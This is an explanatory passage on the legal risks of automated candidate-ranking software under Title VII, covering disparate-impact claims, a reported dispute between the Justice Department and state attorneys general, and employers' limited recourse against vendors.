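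The accuracy of a ranking can still matter in a discrimination case, but usually only after the plaintiffs have shown that the ranking harms a protected group. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the employer can then defend it as job-related and consistent with business necessity. A case against a random ranking would rarely reach that stage, because a random ranking harms all groups equally. The legal basis for such cases is also disputed. Mills reports that the Justice Department argued in a June 2026 memorandum that federal guidelines on these cases conflict with Title VII, and that the attorneys general of 14 states replied in September that the doctrine behind them remains lawful.

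The employer also loses when unsuitable people fill its short list, and could in principle sue the vendor for breach of contract. It would first have to discover the fault and prove it, and it would have no evidence if it had never tested the software. Vendors' contracts also tend to shift the risk to customers, according to commentary in the National Law Review.
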